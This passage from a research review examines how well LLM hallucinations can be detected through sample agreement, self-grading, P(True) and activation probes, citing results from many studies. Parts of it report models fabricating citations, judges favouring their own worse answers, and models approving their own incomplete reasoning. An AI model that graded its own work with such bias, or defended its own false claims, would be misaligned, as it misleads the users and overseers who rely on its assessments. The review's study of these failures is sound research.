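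This only partly solves the problem. The new measures use different formulas but the same three responses, and responses that share an answer tend to share words. In a stricter check, Darshan and colleagues drew 18 samples from LLaDA for each of 50 questions per dataset, used nine to classify the error and scored the detectors on the other nine. The embedding gap was 0.29 on TriviaQA, 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.02 on PopQA. Using separate samples removes the effect of a lucky draw, but a model that repeats an answer in nine samples will usually repeat it in the next nine, so the detector is still not independent of the repetition that defines the group.

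The most convincing of these tests uses a record of how each response was generated, rather than a comparison between samples. LLaDA and Dream both build a response over 128 steps, and the record shows when the model settled on a word and how confident it was. A classifier that used only this record had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on LLaDA's repeated errors and 0.72 to 0.89 on its varying ones, an average gap of about 0.11. For Dream, the gap ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, and only the largest was statistically significant.

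LLaDA's drop of 0.11 is close to the drops of 0.12 and 0.14 that Tan and colleagues found for P(True) and the probe. The models and methods differ, so the match may be partly luck. Still, when a detector doesn't rely on agreement, its AUROC seems to be roughly 0.1 lower on repeated errors, about a quarter of the drop for semantic entropy.

How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors are repeated. Darshan and colleagues' estimates vary widely between models and between ways of comparing answers. The ranges below cover the three question sets.

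| Model | Repeated errors, by word overlap | Repeated errors, by mutual entailment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream | 16–30% | 7–20% |

Dream has the smallest share under either test, and differences in the questions don't explain why. LLaDA and Dream failed 347 of the same questions. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Dickens's unfinished last novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream answered *Bleak House* once and gave two other wrong titles. However, the two models use different samplers, and the scripts had no temperature setting that the researchers could match. Some of the difference may therefore come from how randomly the software draws the words.

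The label is also unstable with only three samples. When Darshan and colleagues reclassified LLaDA's errors using 18 samples, about 79% kept their label. They also tested whether repeated errors are associated with well-known subjects and found no support for this.

### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement on a larger scale. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course ran three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, then checked whether that answer was right.

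More agreement was associated with more right answers in all 12 comparisons, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one, ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

GPT-4.1 repeated its answers the most. In 77% of its GPQA entries (an entry is one person's 50 samples for one question), at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer. GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement entries and 52% of all its GPQA entries, so high agreement lowered the chance of an error by only four percentage points. When people told the mini version to reason step by step, its error rate was 42% overall and 28% at high agreement, so agreement was considerably more useful there. Nano's error rate was 60% overall and 50% at high agreement, slightly above GPT-4.1's high-agreement rate.

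Each person wrote their own prompt, yet many of these errors persisted across prompts. On 28% of GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with high agreement for everyone who tried the question. A few of the official answers may be mistaken, which would make a model look confidently wrong when it was right.

Ding also tested whether the models were repeating an answer or a position in the list. On 48 GPQA questions, Ding shuffled the options twice and tracked which text each letter stood for. Mini chose the same text in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever its text. Fifty samples in a fixed order can therefore agree partly because the model favors, say, the third option. A judge would be right to call the 50 answers the same, but their agreement would be poor evidence that the answer is correct.

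To see whether another company's models behave the same way, Ding drew ten samples per question from three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, with at least 80% of its samples matching on 88% of the questions. Its answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where its samples agreed that often. Across all the questions, Opus was right on 58% and Sonnet on 63%, but this is a difference of only about two questions, so it is weak evidence that the larger model was less accurate.

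The Claude models often made the same errors as GPT-4.1. Ding compared them on the 46 questions that both sets of runs covered:

| Claude model | Questions both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The overlap was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Ding calls the comparison exploratory because it used few samples and had no control over temperature. It still gives a reason not to treat agreement between models from different companies as proof that an answer is true.

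Other reasons for caution are that the course participants may have shared code and that nobody recorded which exact versions of the models they used. Ding later repeated part of the comparison with known versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did and were no more accurate, but the other differences were too small to be conclusive on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now, and the main study included no models trained to reason before answering.

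Multiple choice is a particularly hard test for agreement. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and its lucky guesses look just like its unlucky ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out how much this limits any detector that uses only the model's own output. If a is the model's accuracy, c is the chance rate, and the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly, then it knows a share K of the answers:

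K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly. With a chance rate of 25%, K is 0.18 and more than half of its right answers are lucky guesses, so no detector of this kind can score above about 0.73. Agreement scored 0.605, which is poor, but less so compared with 0.73 than with a perfect score of 1. The 0.73 limit is only approximate because real models don't guess evenly, as the neglect of option D shows.

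Agreement among a model's answers can be useless for catching false ones when the model is close to guessing. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right on 37% of all questions and on 52.5% of those where at least three-quarters of the samples agreed. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 31% and 29%. The 29% is based on only 35 questions, so it shows that agreement didn't help noticeably, but not that Llama's answers were worse when its samples agreed.

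Repetition can also be a poor guide to false answers on open-ended questions, if they target claims in which models have high confidence. On TruthfulQA, where Ganesh and colleagues found mostly stable errors, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar each model's own samples were on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

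### Better models, more concentrated errors

Althoubi tested how reasoning affects repetition by running the same Qwen3 models, at 8 and 32 billion parameters, with and without a written chain of reasoning. Each model answered five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions in both modes, with eight samples per question.

The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If five of the eight samples are wrong and four of those five give the same answer, 12 of the 20 ordered pairs match, so the chance is 0.6. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Models make fewer errors with reasoning, so the rise might only mean that the remaining errors are on questions with one tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore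 repeated the comparison on questions that had at least two wrong samples both with and without reasoning. Reasoning still raised the chance of a match in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

Agreement among samples still distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning and 0.87 to 0.96 without. Reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%, so there were far fewer errors that could concentrate on one answer.

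The same may be true of stronger models. Bahuguna summarizes results by Zhang and colleagues (2026) for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. The researchers reworded the inputs without changing their meaning, and found that 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, it might then answer 6 of those 10 consistently. If it also answers the other 90 consistently, only 6 of its 96 consistent answers are wrong, or about 6%. A repeated answer from this model is therefore very likely to be right, but someone who looks for errors by checking for disagreement will miss most of them.

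Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B under many rewordings, instructions and sampling settings. At first, 36% of the wrongly answered questions never produced a right answer or an expression of doubt. That share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and nearly all the questions that accounted for the drop now produced some expression of doubt. A single expression of doubt under any of the conditions was enough to reclassify a question, so the models didn't necessarily admit ignorance when they saw the original wording.

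Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34% of the persistent errors before this change and 50% after it. They missed about 36% of the errors that some variation could correct, both before and after the change. So persistent errors were harder to detect only once the model could express doubt, although the detectors differed so widely that these averages are rough. The result from before the change doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, because the wrong answers in a persistent error can still vary, and a detector can measure that variation.

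### Where agreement is still useful

Agreement works best when a question has many possible wrong answers and few right ones. Two random guesses on a four-option question match a quarter of the time, while two random whole numbers from 0 to 999 match once in a thousand. This may be why Ding found stronger correlations on AIME, where answers are whole numbers in that range, than on GPQA, which has four options per question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that agreement tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of model and question set, but stresses that the agreement rate isn't the probability of being correct. A model whose samples agree 90% of the time may be right much less often.

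Other simple signals aren't clearly better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement, 0.19 with P(True) and 0.21 with mini's stated confidence. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance.

A system can also use agreement between samples to decide when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a system that stops once a consensus appears. It needed an average of 20 samples instead of 50, and its majority answers were wrong just as often. Stopping early on a repeated error does no extra harm here, because the full 50 samples would have produced the same wrong answer.

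Whether majority voting helps also depends on how concentrated the errors are. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. A vote over 64 samples will almost always be right. If the 60% all goes to one wrong answer, the vote will usually be wrong. Bahuguna found that voting over 64 samples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a right answer on 57% of GPQA questions. Average accuracy still rose from 34% to 37%, because the gains on some questions were large. Althoubi gave more weight to answers with higher confidence scores, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set was significantly better than plain voting.

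Ding found agreement less useful for deciding when to consult a more expensive model. A simulated system started with a cheap model and passed questions on when agreement was low. At best it answered 36% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 34% when it passed questions on at random. Using mini alone gave 40%. Much of the problem was the last step, which sent the hardest questions to GPT-4.1, a model that was more consistent than mini but no more accurate.

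## How well can a model grade its own factual claims?

Suppose a model has written that Masahito Noto plays baseball. A user can ask the model to grade the claim instead of drawing more samples and counting how many agree. The simplest way is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it true that Noto plays baseball?" P(True) uses the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next token, so it can distinguish a yes at 55% from a yes at 99%. If the developer doesn't release token probabilities, a user can ask for a stated confidence, which is a percentage that the model writes out. Indirect questioning asks for a related detail, such as the club Noto plays for, several times in separate conversations, without asking whether the claim is true. It treats disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model made the claim up.

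*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). It found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format, meaning that about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be correct were correct. Models also graded an answer better when they were first shown many of their own samples. Different samples, such as "baseball", "tennis" and "golf", are evidence that the model was guessing. Ten copies of "baseball" would presumably make a repeated error look more likely to be correct.

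*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) later compared P(True) with stated confidence on answers to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and neither was clearly better. Both had an AUROC of about 0.81 on answers by Llama 3.1 8B. On answers by Gemma 3 27B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.71 and stated confidence had 0.74. Both methods were better at ranking answers than at estimating the probability that an answer was right, and their scores differed from the actual rate of right answers by 16 to 22 percentage points on average.

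### Asking about a paper that doesn't exist

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, compared direct and indirect questions about book and article titles. They asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for it in quotation marks found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's labels matched the Bing results on at least 99.

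The direct question came in three forms. The first asked only whether the reference existed, the second added that a language model had produced the title, and the third also included other titles for comparison. Each model answered each form ten times, and the score was the share of yes answers.

For the indirect question, the researchers asked the model three times, in separate sessions, who had written the work. The same model then read the lists of authors in pairs and rated their overlap from 0 to 100%. When asked about "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", for example, the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one answer and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another. It rated the overlap at 0%. The study is one of the few in which a model compares its own hallucinations. Agrawal and colleagues report that the models matched names accurately, and better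 than simple string matching did, but they give no error rate.

| Model | Invented titles | Best single question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Direct (AUROC 0.887), with indirect close behind (0.878) |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct, saying that a model wrote the title |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct, saying that a model wrote the title |

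Averaging the direct and indirect scores worked best for every model, but Agrawal and colleagues found none of the methods effective for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models. They call the checks "partially reliable indicators", which seems fair.

They also published the indirect scores for a random sample of titles, 30 invented and 30 real for each of two models. A score of 1 means the three lists of authors matched completely.

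| Titles | Score 0 | In between | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, invented | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, invented | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 11 | 11 |

Complete disagreement was the normal result for an invented title. But 8 of ChatGPT's 30 real titles also scored 0, so a user who deleted every title with that score would lose about a quarter of the genuine ones. (One of GPT-4's 30 "invented" titles, on intellectual property law, appears to be real, because the closest match that the researchers found by hand was identical.)

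### Why invented details tend to vary

When a model has seen a paper's authors many times in training, one list of names is far more probable than any other. An invented title has no such list, so the model produces names that suit the topic. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes this in fabricated citations, whose author lists recombine real-sounding surnames from the field. If 50 surnames were equally plausible, they could form 19,600 sets of three authors, and two invented lists would almost never match. An invented publication year has perhaps ten plausible values, so two guesses would agree about a tenth of the time. Like agreement between samples, an indirect question works best when it has many plausible answers.

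Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found the same pattern in whole citations. Ten models each answered every request for references three times. Of the citations that a model gave in only one run, 28.6% matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or three. Naser concludes that invented citations vary between runs while real ones recur reliably. The claim about real citations is too strong, since more than a quarter of the citations that appeared only once were real. A separate check also found that 8 of 75 citations the databases had failed to match did exist, so the unmatched 11% of recurring citations aren't all repeated errors.

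In the exceptions, an invented title closely resembles a famous one, so the model repeatedly names the famous author and indirect questioning scores the invented reference as genuine. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote the real book *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title that began with "Exploratory Data Analysis", two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book of that name.

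The author test can also wrongly flag a real paper as fake if a model knows the paper but not who wrote it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, had models supply a missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages, without web search. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the co-authors were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced such references about equally often (78% and 77% of responses), but Opus got the authors right in 79% of them and Sonnet in 29%. Asking Sonnet repeatedly for full author lists might therefore make many real papers look fake. Comparing only the first authors would probably help, though Topaz and colleagues did not test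 this.

Claude Opus 4.8 graded itself differently, by declining 52.1% of the requests because it couldn't give reliable details. It fabricated references in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models, but in 21.3% of the requests it answered. The rate for Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, was 13.0%. Declining prevented some fabrications, but readers would still need to check the references Opus 4.8 did give.

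### Writing something, then grading it

References are convenient to study because each one either exists or doesn't. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) looked at a wider range of claims and measured whether a model's grade matches what it had set out to write. For each question from five benchmarks, the model named the underlying concept, such as "opportunity cost", then wrote something with a specified property, such as a valid example of the concept. In a new prompt, the same model judged whether the text had that property. Mancoridis and Hitzig call the rate of agreement between writing and grading self-consistency, a measure that does not concern whether repeated samples match.

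One study ran 12 tests of this kind on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and collected 3,951 instances covering 491 concepts. If a model got the original multiple-choice question wrong, the study left that question out.

Random answers agree half the time on a yes-or-no test but only a fifth of the time on a question with five options. The researchers therefore corrected each agreement rate p for the rate expected by chance, p₀:

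corrected agreement = (p − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

Scores are rescaled so that chance performance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. On a yes-or-no test, 83% agreement becomes (0.83 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.66. In two of the 12 tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, and then has to solve it. The other ten tests end in a yes or a no, and the table gives their averages over all ten models.

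| What the model wrote and then graded | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| An example with at least one wrong attribute | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| A valid example of a concept | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasons | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| An example with true attributes | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Properties that a concept reliably has | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| An invalid example | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| A right answer with right reasons | 0.83 | 0.66 |
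| A list of true examples | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasons | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasons | 0.46 | −0.08 |

In the last row, the model had to give a correct answer but leave out a step that the argument needed, and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete. Average agreement was 0.46, with a standard error of 0.03, which is not distinguishable from chance. Agreement varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed in only 23% of cases, so it usually judged its reasoning complete even though it had been told to leave out a step.

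In one example, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed a girl's knee pain but left the X-ray finding out of its explanation, then denied that anything was missing. It may have failed at grading, or it may have treated the explanation as sufficient when writing it, in which case the writing step failed and it graded honestly. The test records only the mismatch, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. The result is still worrying for factual claims, because missing evidence is harder to spot than a false statement, and much plausible false text leaves evidence out.

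The scores in the other nine rows may be inflated. In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" counts as agreement, even when the property is a fault. In the test for wrong reasons, for instance, the model must judge whether the reasoning is incorrect. A model that always said yes would therefore score a perfect 1 on every row, and the correction for chance wouldn't prevent this, because it treats yes and no as equally likely. The incomplete-reasons row shows that the models don't always say yes, but Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't separate real agreement from a habit of saying yes in the other rows. If half the questions were reversed ("Is the reasoning complete?"), a model that always said yes would score no better than chance.

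### Consistent models and medical mistakes

It seems natural to prefer a model whose grades match its own writing. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this against a collection of 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness, and the model focused on anxiety when it should have led with urgent safety instructions. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated the share of known mistakes the model reproduced.

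Models with higher agreement between writing and grading reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient was 1.116 on the log-odds scale (p = 0.036), so an increase of 0.2 in corrected agreement, about one standard deviation, multiplies the odds of reproducing a mistake by 1.25. That would correspond to reproducing about 35% of the mistakes instead of 30%.

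This result comes from comparing at most ten models. When the researchers compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Knowing that a model is very consistent about seizures and less so about asthma doesn't help predict which of the two it will get wrong. The result also depends heavily on the incomplete-reasons test, the odd row in the table. Without that test, the coefficient drops from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for clustering by model (p = 0.24).

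A tendency to say yes might even explain the link. A model that readily agrees would score well on tests where yes is the right answer, and it might also go along with a patient who suspects that chest tightness is only anxiety. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the data don't rule it out. The study shows only that a model can consistently approve its own work without being any safer.

### Does a model have special access to its own errors?

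A model grades its own claim using the same training that produced the claim. If that training left it with a false association between Noto and baseball, the association will usually affect the grade too. This is why P(True) does worse on repeated errors than on varying ones, though it stays above chance. Similarly, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) found in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* that models reasoning step by step can detect their own hallucinations when their parameters hold enough knowledge of the subject.

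Self-grading may have a compensating advantage if a model has information about its own uncertainty that nobody else has. Under the usual test, set out in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model has privileged access to its own state only if it reports on that state better than another model given the same text. Without this comparison, good self-grading may show only that the model can tell a hard question from an easy one.

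Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do just as well. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at grading both its own answers and Llama's, probably because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly itself (it scores 83.5% on MMLU).

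Training on a record of past results helped a grader more than being the model that gave the answer. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the successes and failures of eight models. It predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B, well above P(True) and stated confidence on the same answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. Two models are right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. The researchers trained small classifiers on the internal activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then compared them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A classifier that used the model's own activations beat one that used another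 model's by about 5% on factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics. This difference makes sense if recalling a fact depends on what a particular model retained, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

So models seem to have some private information about their factual errors, but not much. A classifier extracted that information, and Ashuach and colleagues don't show that the models could use it themselves when asked whether an answer is right. Studies of behaviour other than factual accuracy haven't settled the matter. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for example, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own responses, but each predicted its own responses no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

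### Favouring its own text

A grader may also favor its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models can pick out their own summaries and tend to prefer them. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), which builds on that work, models that were better at recognizing their own text preferred it more strongly, and further training strengthened both the recognition and the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same association when models grade against a checklist, most clearly on programming tasks.

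Such findings may not reflect self-preference, because a model is usually a poor judge of questions it can't answer, whoever wrote the text. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took cases where the judge's own response was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still chose its own. Then they replaced the judge's response with an equally bad one from a different model and measured how often the judge chose that. Only the difference between the two rates can be attributed to self-preference.

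Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. None remained on the summaries from the original 2024 experiments, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own.

Factual questions were less reassuring. On TruthfulQA, more of the bias remained than in most other tasks:

| Judge | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
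|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.4% | 11.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.9% | 12.3 points |

Three other language models decided which answers were worse, so the labels may contain errors. If the labels are correct, Qwen would have accepted a bad answer about 27% of the time when another model wrote it, and 12 percentage points more often when Qwen wrote it. Qwen therefore accepts bad answers mostly because it can't recognize the falsehood. The overall result also held when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacement responses with the same wrong answer as the judge's. A judge that shares a mistake will tend to accept it from anyone, so disguising who wrote the text has limited benefit for a user.

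### When grading is easier than writing

Self-grading can still be useful when a claim is much easier to check than to produce. For example, the model that denied that 3691 is prime gave 7 and 13 as divisors. Finding the divisors of a four-digit number can take many attempts, but testing these two takes two short divisions, and both leave a remainder. A birthday or a list of authors has no such test, so the grader has to rely on memory.

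Even then, grading can correct an error that came from random sampling. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, it will write the wrong one in about four samples out of ten, but it may still identify the right one when asked. Agrawal and colleagues argue more broadly that if a model can identify its own invented references, part of the fault lies in how it generates text and not in what it has learned. The argument doesn't extend to a repeated error, where the false answer is the more probable one.

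Training can make a model act on such doubts. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to verify their own facts, and one version of the method cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 24%. Right answers also fell, from 44% to 35%, because the model declined some questions it could have answered.

A fresh conversation also helps because a model that has just made a claim is continuing a text in which the claim is already true, and it often defends the claim. ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their own false explanations when researchers presented them separately. Agrawal and colleagues asked who wrote each reference in separate sessions so that one invented list could not influence the next.

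Retrieved evidence changes the task more fundamentally, because the grader can read the answer instead of having to remember it. A database entry for a paper would settle who wrote it. Topaz and colleagues recommend copying the whole record from the database, since models often complete a partly remembered record with invented names. But access to evidence doesn't ensure that a model uses it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models given real search results still fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

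## Can a model's internal states tell one kind of error from another?

Two false answers can have the same cause even if they share no words. For example, a model that knows nothing about Masahito Noto might guess both his sport and his birthplace from his name. Comparing the two answers or asking the model to grade them would not reveal the shared cause, so researchers have looked at the computation that produces errors. They can sort errors into broad kinds with moderate success, but that is far from showing that two particular errors have the same cause.

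### What a probe can show

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, the activations. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the list typically has about 4,000 entries. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

To train a probe, researchers ask the model many questions, mark its answers right or wrong, and save its activations at one layer and one token. They then find the weights that best separate the right answers from the wrong ones and test the probe on new questions.

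A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that helps predict errors, but that information may not be about truth. Models are wrong more often about obscure people, so a probe that detected only how familiar a name is would still predict many errors.

A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its activations. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) trained a probe on Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, to tell prompts with a true premise from prompts with a false one. The probe was 77% accurate at its best layer. They then removed the direction the probe relied on from the model's activations while it answered, and this corrected none of 25 wrong answers. However, they removed it only in later layers, where the probe was about 61% accurate, so removing it in earlier layers might have had more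 effect.

### Reading the pattern of errors from one answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens at which probes best predict whether an answer is right. Earlier studies had mostly probed the end of the question or the end of the reply. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", probes worked best on the answer, "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the answer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. Probes also reached 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama at the end of the question, before the models had written anything, so part of the signal must concern the question and not the particular answer.

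The researchers then drew 30 samples per trivia question at temperature 1 and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. For each group, they trained a probe to distinguish that group from the others, using the activations from a single temperature-0 answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models.

| Pattern in the 30 samples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
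| A refusal in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| The right answer in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |

A probe can therefore predict quite well from one answer whether further samples would scatter. Repeated errors are much harder to pick out. The other groups include questions that the model usually answers correctly, so we would expect a low score if the model's internal states are similar for repeated errors and learned facts. The low score also fits the drop that Tan and colleagues found when they tested probes on repeated errors.

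The activations still contain some useful information about these questions. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose the best of the 30 samples, which raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. A majority vote gets almost all of these questions wrong by definition, so accuracy had plenty of room to rise. But the probe often chose a rare right answer over a common wrong one.

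These probes transferred poorly between tasks. The researchers trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely did better than a score based on the model's output probabilities, even though the measure gave full credit to a probe that ranked answers in exactly the wrong order. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

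### False answers that use real recall

A false answer can draw on something the model has learned. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text, which may lead a model to write that he was born there (he was born in Honolulu). *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about someone named Brenda Johnston but writes that she was born in Portland, the paper calls the error unassociated.

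The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. To classify a wrong answer, they blocked information from the person's name from reaching the rest of the computation and measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted. They counted the error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for right answers. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

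The researchers propose that associated errors use the same recall process as right answers. At the tokens of a person's name, early layers gather what the model has learned about that person. Middle layers pass this information to the last token of the prompt, and late layers pick out one detail as the answer. The process runs normally for the question about Obama's birthplace but yields "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". An unassociated error makes little use of this process, because the model has little to recall. If this is right, activations show whether the model is recalling something about the person but reveal little about whether what it recalls is true.

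The detection results for Llama fit this account:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they identify unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does. Much of what the probe detects could therefore be unfamiliarity. Sample agreement is much less useful for identifying associated errors, which suggests that the model often repeats them. Associated errors aren't always repeated, though, since a person's name can be associated with several wrong answers.

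Associated errors are also more common in answers about the most-viewed people, where readers may least expect mistakes. They made up 14% of all answers about these people, and unassociated errors made up 34%, so about three in ten errors were associated. For the least-viewed people, the figures were 1% and 94%.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly.

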